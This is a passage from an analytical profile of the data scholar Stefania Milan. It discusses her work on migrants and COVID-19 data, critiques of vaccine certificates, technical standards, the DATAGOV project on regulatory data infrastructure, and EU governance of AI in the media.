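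The Dutch contact-tracing app supports part of her criticism. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* (Siffels and Sharon, 2024) recounts that the government announced the app in April 2020 to relieve overworked human tracers. It came out six months later, unchanged, although the problem had changed drastically. This is evidence of a solution in search of a problem, but not of whether the designers had a standard human in mind. *Technological Remedies for Social Problems* (2024) proposes a neutral definition of techno-solutionism, which requires critics to explain what is wrong with each technology instead of relying on the label. Milan does more of that explaining in her work on migrants and vaccine certificates.

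### COVID-19 from the Margins

In May 2020 Milan, Treré and Silvia Masiero, an information systems scholar then at Loughborough University, launched a blog called "COVID-19 from the Margins" within the Big Data from the South Initiative. The University of Amsterdam (2020) said the blog would give a platform to groups hit hard by the pandemic. These included families who normally collected food rations by passing a biometric check, such as a fingerprint scan, and had lost that access.

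The blog became a free book in February 2021. It has 75 authors and 282 pages, according to DATACTIVE's *NOW OUT* (2021). IAMCR's *COVID-19 from the Margins* lists its languages as English, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese and Italian. At a Berkman Klein Center (2021) event at Harvard that April, Milan said the editors wanted people to make room for another way of telling the pandemic's story, with the margins of society as its frame of reference.

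Publishing in five languages puts the initiative's principles into practice, since authors could take part without writing in English. How far marginalised people spoke for themselves is less clear. The editors asked for "research-informed analyses", which academics and experienced activists are better placed to write than a family that has lost its rations. *COVID-19 from the margins* (Masiero, Milan and Treré, 2023) describes the blog as a space for authors to voice "silenced narratives", which they can do on other people's behalf.

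### The case of undocumented migrants

Better counting does not always benefit the people counted. Milan studied this problem with Annalisa Pelizza and Yoren Lausberg of Processing Citizenship, a research programme at the University of Bologna. In *The dilemma of making migrants visible to COVID-19 counting*, Pelizza, Lausberg and Milan (2020) asked under what conditions it would be just to count undocumented migrants. They developed their answer in the journal *Data & Policy* the following year.

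A migrant without papers may normally be safer if the authorities do not know about them, because a record can lead to deportation. But during a pandemic, being unknown to the authorities may leave the same person untested and untreated, which also endangers the people around them. Singapore's authorities at first waited for people to come to health facilities. Migrant workers in crowded dormitories did not come, and testing teams reached them only after infections had risen into the thousands.

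A clinic that records these workers can treat them, but the record may also reach the police. Pelizza, Milan and Lausberg argue that the risk depends on how officials design the database. It matters what data they collect and for what purpose, which other systems can read it, and how long they keep it. The authors combine these choices into four scenarios:

- In the "minimalist" scenario, only medical staff see the data, and they keep it only until the pandemic ends or a vaccine arrives.
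- In the "creeping" scenario, migrants get the same care, but law enforcement can later use the data to find them.
- In the "pragmatist" scenario, health authorities, employers and labour authorities share medical and work data for a limited time, without the police. Italy tried something similar when it ran short of farm workers.
- In the "de facto inclusion" scenario, migrants also gain access to housing, education, welfare and banking, and each agency sees only the data it needs.

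The authors prefer the last scenario, though they admit it is the hardest to carry out. They compare it to Portugal's decision to give people waiting for asylum decisions access to health care, jobs and welfare. One of their technical suggestions conflicts with their principles. They want people to have the right to delete their data, yet they mention blockchains as a way to give migrants control over it, and a blockchain is a shared record whose entries are very hard to delete.

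A larger difficulty is that migrants will not use the arrangement unless they trust it, and the next government could break a promise to keep the police out. The proposal partly addresses this by setting expiry dates on intrusive measures and giving shelters, unions and migrant-led organisations a role in the counting. These groups might persuade people to come forward, but they could not stop a later parliament from changing the law.

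### Vaccine certificates

SSHAP's *Equitable engagement to promote COVID-19 vaccine uptake among undocumented urban migrants*, a briefing on Rome, notes that vaccination campaigns regarded the same people as among the "hardest to reach". Anyone the campaigns missed would also lack a certificate when governments began to ask for proof of vaccination.

In March 2021 the European Commission proposed a digital certificate to "facilitate safe free movement" within the European Union. Milan criticised such schemes in *Promises Made to Be Broken* (2021), written with Michael Veale of University College London, Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University and Seda Gürses of TU Delft. They call the schemes "theatre", after "security theatre", which means visible checks that make people feel protected without doing much to protect them.

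Their technical argument starts with vaccination centres, where staff worked for speed and often did not verify who people were, so even a very secure app would rely on unreliable records. Restaurants had neither the staff nor the incentive to check customers carefully. Immunity also fades, differs from person to person and weakens against new variants, so a certificate presents an uncertain estimate as a fixed fact about its holder.

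Milan and colleagues think the systems would still have serious effects. Companies that verify identity could become intermediaries that are hard to remove, and governments could find new uses for the infrastructure after the pandemic. People in countries with few vaccines would find it harder to travel, study abroad or join their families. Milan and colleagues also argue that the yellow fever certificate encourages vaccination for the common good, whereas the new certificates give some individuals privileges over others.

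The two halves of this argument conflict, because a check that anyone can evade should not exclude many people. Both can be true only if some people can evade it more easily than others. The article gives some support for this by saying that airports could enforce the rules much better than restaurants. An unvaccinated European could perhaps evade the check at a bar, while an unvaccinated traveller from a poorer country would face it at the border.

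Supporters saw COVID-19 certificates as a measured alternative to quarantines, closures and stay-at-home orders, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Understanding COVID-19 certificates in the context of recent health securitisation trends*. Support extended beyond rich countries, and the African Union sponsored its own system to make travel within Africa easier. The World Health Organization accepted digital vaccination certificates but opposed requiring them for international travel.

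Much of the dispute depends on what governments would have done without certificates. If they would have kept everyone at home, certificates gave some people back their freedom without taking any from the rest. If they would have reopened anyway, certificates added a barrier. Milan and colleagues argue that certificates could do harm even in the first case, because wealthy people who no longer feel the restrictions may lose interest in ending the pandemic for everybody else.

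Milan applied the argument to the EU certificate in her interview with CORDIS. She said it formalised the distinction between vaccinated and unvaccinated people and would eventually exclude the unvaccinated, especially in the southern hemisphere, where vaccines were scarce. Her account leaves out that people could also qualify with a test result or proof of recovery, as TITiPI's *When governments move fast and break things* explains. These alternatives softened the exclusion, though repeated tests were still inconvenient. TITiPI, a group that includes Gürses, criticised the EU institutions for agreeing the rules in record time without assessing their impact.

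Milan and colleagues predicted that certificates would have a negligible effect on the spread of the virus. The EU scheme was still a proposal when they wrote, so they argued from its design, and they paid little attention to whether certificates might persuade more people to get vaccinated. In *COVID-19 Health Certificates*, Marelli, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) later analysed how nine European countries introduced and debated certificates, but testing the prediction would require comparing infections and vaccination rates with and without them.

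Milan also saw the certificate as part of a wider change, in which contact-tracing apps, thermal cameras and educational platforms were taking over work that public officials used to do. She calls such systems regulatory data infrastructure and made them a focus of her professorship in 2022.

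## What does she work on now, and what does she say about AI?

The University of Amsterdam made Milan Professor of Critical Data Studies in 2022. It announced that she would use the chair to study "governance by data infrastructure". By this she means governing through regulatory data infrastructure, such as the vaccination certificates she had criticised the year before. According to the announcement, the pandemic had overridden public concern about privacy, and these systems were spreading "at high societal costs".

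Milan's own comments in the announcement were more hopeful. She said she was interested in the "self-organisation, emancipation and autonomy" that digital infrastructure makes possible, which would also have fitted her thesis on activists' servers. The new programme, however, is mostly about infrastructure that people have to use but did not help build.

She had several smaller projects at the time. She was a co-principal investigator in e-LADDA, a European training network that studied whether tablets and robots help or hinder young children's language development. She also co-led a 125,000-euro hub in Amsterdam on cloud computing and sustainable digitalisation in Europe. A third project, on designing a fair digital asylum procedure, was closer to her pandemic work on undocumented migrants.

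### Technical standards

When she took the chair, Milan was already leading IN-SIGHT, a project on technical standards that ran from 2020 to 2024 with 750,000 euros from the Dutch Research Council. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets equipment or databases from different makers work together. Standard-making is a "blind spot", according to the project summary on her University of Amsterdam profile, because it affects how people exercise their rights but users rarely see it happen.

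Mobile phones show how a specification can affect rights. In older networks, a phone sometimes transmitted its permanent subscriber number unencrypted, so anyone with a fake base station could find out which phones were nearby. The 5G standard allows phones to encrypt that number. The engineers who made this change made a decision about privacy, whether or not they considered it political.

IN-SIGHT covered 5G, security standards for internet-connected devices, and digital identity standards, such as those behind DigiD, the login Dutch residents use for government services. Milan wrote its main theoretical article, *The Making of International Communication Standards* (2022), with Niels ten Oever, who had first-hand experience of standards bodies and internet governance, as she did from ICANN. They review the history of standards from the telegraph to the internet and 5G, and argue that a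 theory of standardisation has to be a theory of power as well as of technology and institutions.

They distinguish economic power (control over capital) from political power (control over practice) and ideological power (control over "rationalities", or what people in the field accept as a good reason). A company gains economic power, for instance, when a standard requires its patents, because competitors must pay for licences. Engineers exercise ideological power, probably without noticing, when they agree that speed is a reason to change a design and that human rights are someone else's responsibility.

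Ten Oever and Milan do not think that any one kind of power determines the outcome. Their theory avoids the crude claim that the biggest company always wins, but it is hard to test because some mixture of the three kinds of power could account for almost any standard. A literature review can show that each kind mattered at some point, but showing which mattered most, and when, would take close studies of particular standards. Ten Oever and Milan also consider whether the public interest has any place in such a theory. It is odd that this needs asking, since nearly everyone uses the systems involved.

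For *Public values for digital technologies* (2024), Driessen, van de Koppel and colleagues, including Milan and ten Oever, worked with I&O Research, the polling company from the Facebook election study. They found that most Dutch citizens are positive about digital technologies but worry about security and privacy, and do not think they can influence standards. People who were more self-reliant did not feel more influential. This suggests that teaching digital skills, a popular remedy for this kind of problem, would not make people feel they had a say. Their sense that they lack influence is probably accurate, given how hard Milan found it to keep up with full-time lobbyists at ICANN.

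Milan had also planned to help produce standards that would be "value- and rights-respecting by design". This was bound to be difficult, because researchers cannot make an industry adopt the standards they propose. The project's later work focused on discussion. At a conference called Standards in the Spotlight, held in Amsterdam in March 2025, the computer scientist Steven Pemberton (2025) spoke on a panel called *Data science & the politics of standardization*. A 27-page report, the University of Amsterdam's *Standards in the Spotlight* (2025), followed in October.

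### Regulatory data infrastructure

In April 2024 the University of Amsterdam announced that Milan had won an ERC Advanced Grant for DATAGOV, short for "Governance by Data Infrastructure in the Post-Pandemic Democracy". The university puts the grant at 2.5 million euros and dates the project to 2025–2029. Academia Europaea gives 2024–2029, and the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body that lists Milan in its directory, gives 2025–2030. The 2024 date probably refers to the award. The panel's dates seem most likely, because a five-year project that began partway through 2025 would end in 2030.

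The project's official record, CORDIS's *Navigating governance in a data-driven world*, defines regulatory data infrastructures as systems that generate data for monitoring or decision-making and so take on functions that people inside the state once performed. With an ordinary government database, a clerk in a benefits office might look up an applicant's income and then decide on the claim. Regulatory data infrastructure does more of the clerk's job. For example, a fingerprint scanner at a shop that hands out food rations creates a record each time somebody uses it, and the match determines whether that person gets food. If the scanner cannot read a labourer's worn fingertips, there may be nobody in the shop with the authority to overrule it.

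This is a difference of degree. A health dashboard is one of DATAGOV's own examples, but it is closer to the database, because it shows figures to officials who still make the decision. The university's summary of the project also overstates the change when it describes the functions as "once performed exclusively by humans", because governments have used computers to calculate taxes and benefits for decades. The more recent changes are in how much data the systems collect outside government offices and how often private companies run them.

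DATAGOV's grant covers three technologies:

- Biometrics, which identify people by their bodies, as facial recognition cameras do.
- Digital identity systems, which people use to prove who they are.
- Health technology, including the dashboards that became familiar during the pandemic.

The CORDIS record lists all of these as "consumer technologies". The label draws attention to the companies that sell them, but it fits awkwardly because somebody who needs a digital identity to claim a pension can't go elsewhere, as a consumer usually can.

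Milan plans to compare the European Union with Brazil, India and South Africa. The comparison follows from her criticism of data universalism and could test that criticism, which her 2019 article with Treré did not do. If biometric checks exclude the same kinds of people for the same reasons in India and in Europe, the universalists are partly right.

The comparison is difficult because the EU is not a state. DATAGOV studies how these systems change citizenship, state sovereignty and inequality, and in Europe both national governments and EU institutions influence citizenship and sovereignty. Milan will presumably have to choose particular European countries or systems to make the cases comparable.

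Of the three effects, citizenship concerns how the state recognises people and how they claim their rights from it. Inequality concerns who gains and who loses when a system decides, including people it fails to recognise at all. Sovereignty, the least intuitive of the three, concerns a government's control over the systems it uses. A government that relies on a company's identity software may be unable to inspect the software, change its rules or replace it without shutting down a public service. It would then have lost some of its practical ability to govern, even though it still had the legal authority.

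Milan worries most about this private influence. In an abstract on the Euridice website for a talk moderated by the former ERC president Helga Nowotny, she promised to expose the growing role of the private sector in governing society "and why we should worry". A state doesn't lose sovereignty just by buying goods from companies, so the worry makes more sense when the supplier also sets the rules, for example by choosing how closely two faces must match before the system accepts the match. A state can limit the supplier's power by writing that threshold into the contract and keeping the right to audit the system. DATAGOV could usefully investigate how often states do this.

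### What DATAGOV has done so far

DATAGOV held its opening events in March 2026. On 26 March a small group met for a day of "collective idea generation" to map tensions and explore directions, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Governance by Data Infrastructure* (2026) page. The public kick-off was planned for the next day at Framer Framed, an Amsterdam art space. The invited speakers included Louise Amoore, who studies algorithms and politics at Durham University; Fernando Filgueiras of the Brazilian education ministry; and Rob van Kranenburg of the IEEE Standards Association, which publishes technical standards.

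The University of Amsterdam's announcement, *DATAGOV Kick-off at Framer Framed* (2026), adds education technology to the project as a fourth area. Milan had included educational platforms among her examples in 2022, but they were not one of the three technologies in the grant. The definition is also wider and now covers systems that control access to public services, rights and welfare. The new wording suits digital identity better, because a login may keep someone out of a service without monitoring them or making any decision about their case.

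The team intends to use qualitative methods and "citizen science", in which members of the public help gather evidence. One method is the "walkshop", a workshop in which participants walk through a place and look at its technology. Jonas Breuer, who works on DATAGOV, is particularly interested in walkshops, according to *Jonas Breuer*, his profile on the website of LSTS, a law and technology research group in Brussels. He wrote his doctorate on data protection and rights in "smart cities". In *Infrastructures of governance*, a proposal for a 2026 conference on science and technology studies, he proposed a panel on what happens to the state when privately owned infrastructure takes over regulation, and an accompanying session on walkshops.

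A walkshop seems well suited to cameras, which people can see. It is harder to see how it would work for digital identity software, because participants would have to reconstruct what happened from their own experience of being let in or turned away. That experience is still worth collecting, because an agency's statistics may record a failed login but not the payment somebody missed as a result.

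DATAGOV does not appear to have published any findings yet. Its descriptions contain strong claims that are premises of the research, including that data infrastructures "increasingly decide who is seen, sorted, and served" and that their spread does serious social harm. These premises may well be right, but a digital identity could also help some of the "data poor" by giving them a record they can use to get services, and a fair comparison would have to look for those cases too.

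### AI in the media

Milan's most detailed published work on AI began with a committee. In 2020 she joined a group set up by AI4People, a programme of the Atomium institute in Brussels, to apply the EU's idea of "trustworthy AI" to media and communications. Experts advising the European Commission had drawn up seven requirements for such AI:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
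- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

Half of the committee's twelve members were academics and half came from industry. According to AI4People's *Committee on Media and Technology* page, two worked on policy at Facebook and one was a government affairs director at Microsoft. In their report, *AI4People* (2020), Pierson, Robinson and colleagues mostly accepted the seven requirements and explained how the sector could meet them. They divided the uses of AI into collecting data, generating content, selecting and moderating content, and communicating with people through chatbots and similar tools.

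The academics then returned to the subject without the industry members and were much more critical. In *Governing artificial intelligence in the media and communications sector* (2023), Pierson, Kerr and colleagues argue that the EU's approach has serious blind spots. The Commission's expert group had 52 members, including Google's parent company, but no media scholars and nobody from public service broadcasting. A 2020 Commission policy paper gave examples of high-risk AI in health, transport and farming but none in the media.

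Pierson and colleagues object mainly to how the EU assesses risk. Regulators look at each AI system separately and ask whether it might harm somebody's safety or rights. The researchers think this misses harms that build up gradually and affect society as a whole. For example, recommending one angry video does little damage, but a system that keeps favouring such videos because they hold people's attention may make public debate worse. They also object that the EU treats AI as a tool and pays too little attention to the companies that own the infrastructure around it.

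Pierson and colleagues use online advertising as an example. When someone opens a web page, advertisers bid in an automated auction to show that person an ad, and all the bidders receive personal data, including those who lose. Some companies allegedly take part just to collect the data. Asking for consent does little good, because hardly anyone could understand what they were agreeing to. Pierson and colleagues still want companies to get clear consent before using personal data to train an algorithm, but they accept that individual choices will not prevent every harm.

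They are less convincing on how much damage AI has already done. They write that recommendation systems have been "implicated" in radicalisation and polarisation, but later warn against overestimating these systems' social effects. They also cite a study in which 72 per cent of people who read an AI-generated news story found it credible. That would be alarming if the story was false, but AI-generated news, such as a football report, can be accurate.

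They see benefits as well as harms in the media's use of AI. It can translate public documents into languages such as Irish and spare human moderators some of the worst material. They are often concerned that it favours large companies, which have data and systems that small newsrooms lack and can more easily pay privacy fines. The remedies they mention include Algorithms Exposed, Milan's own project for auditing Facebook.

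The recommendations are surprisingly close to those of 2020. Both texts call for action on "data power", for design that gives users more control, and for "cooperative responsibility" among companies, governments and the public. These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the new criticism by Pierson and colleagues, who say that general principles and corporate self-certification are not enough. The cooperation they propose would therefore need a regulator who can act when a company refuses.

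The 2023 article is dated in places. Its policy analysis centres on documents from before the summer of 2021, including the first draft of the EU's AI Act, and the journal accepted it six months before the release of ChatGPT. One of its criticisms was that the draft gave people no right to redress, but the EU added a right to complain to the authorities before adopting the act in 2024. Pierson and colleagues also welcomed a proposed directive on liability for AI as a first step, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Their argument about gradual harm is less dated because it does not depend on the draft's details.

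The article has seven authors, so it is not possible to say which parts are Milan's, but its emphasis on company power and public functions matches her other work. She has said less about generative AI, which appears in the DATAGOV record only as a factor that, along with the pandemic, is speeding up the digital transition. When she joined the Dutch academy of sciences in 2025, the University of Amsterdam said her work shows how technologies such as AI can undermine democratic processes and what AI means for vulnerable groups in the West and the Global South. Milan does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

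She also uses AI in research. According to Academia Europaea, in 2024 she was leading work on "interpretable" AI, meaning models whose reasoning people can follow, within SPES, a European Commission project on measuring sustainability. She evidently objects to particular uses of the technology and to who controls them.

### Other posts and honours

Milan holds several research affiliations alongside her chair. Her Berkman Klein Center profile lists her as a research associate at the European University Institute, where she took her doctorate. She is associated with a programme there on how automation and AI may affect democratic politics, described on the institute's *Chair Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* page. Some biographies say that she is "affiliated with the Chair", which could be misread as holding it.

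In 2020, she became a faculty associate at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for research on the internet and society. Her Amsterdam profile shows terms only up to 2022/2023, but the European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in Austria, still listed this affiliation when she spoke there in 2025. It is less certain whether she has kept it through 2026.

She held a Francqui Chair, a visiting post funded by a Belgian foundation, at Hasselt University in 2025–2026. The chair was probably the occasion for the university's lecture series *Governing by data infrastructure*, which covered the themes of DATAGOV and ran from October 2025 to September 2026. Jo Pierson, who chaired the AI4People committee, is also at Hasselt.

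Academia Europaea elected Milan to its film, media and visual studies section in 2024, and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) admitted her as an interdisciplinary scholar in 2025. At Durham University's Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, she is to lead the collaboration with Amsterdam and convene the "Publics" research group.
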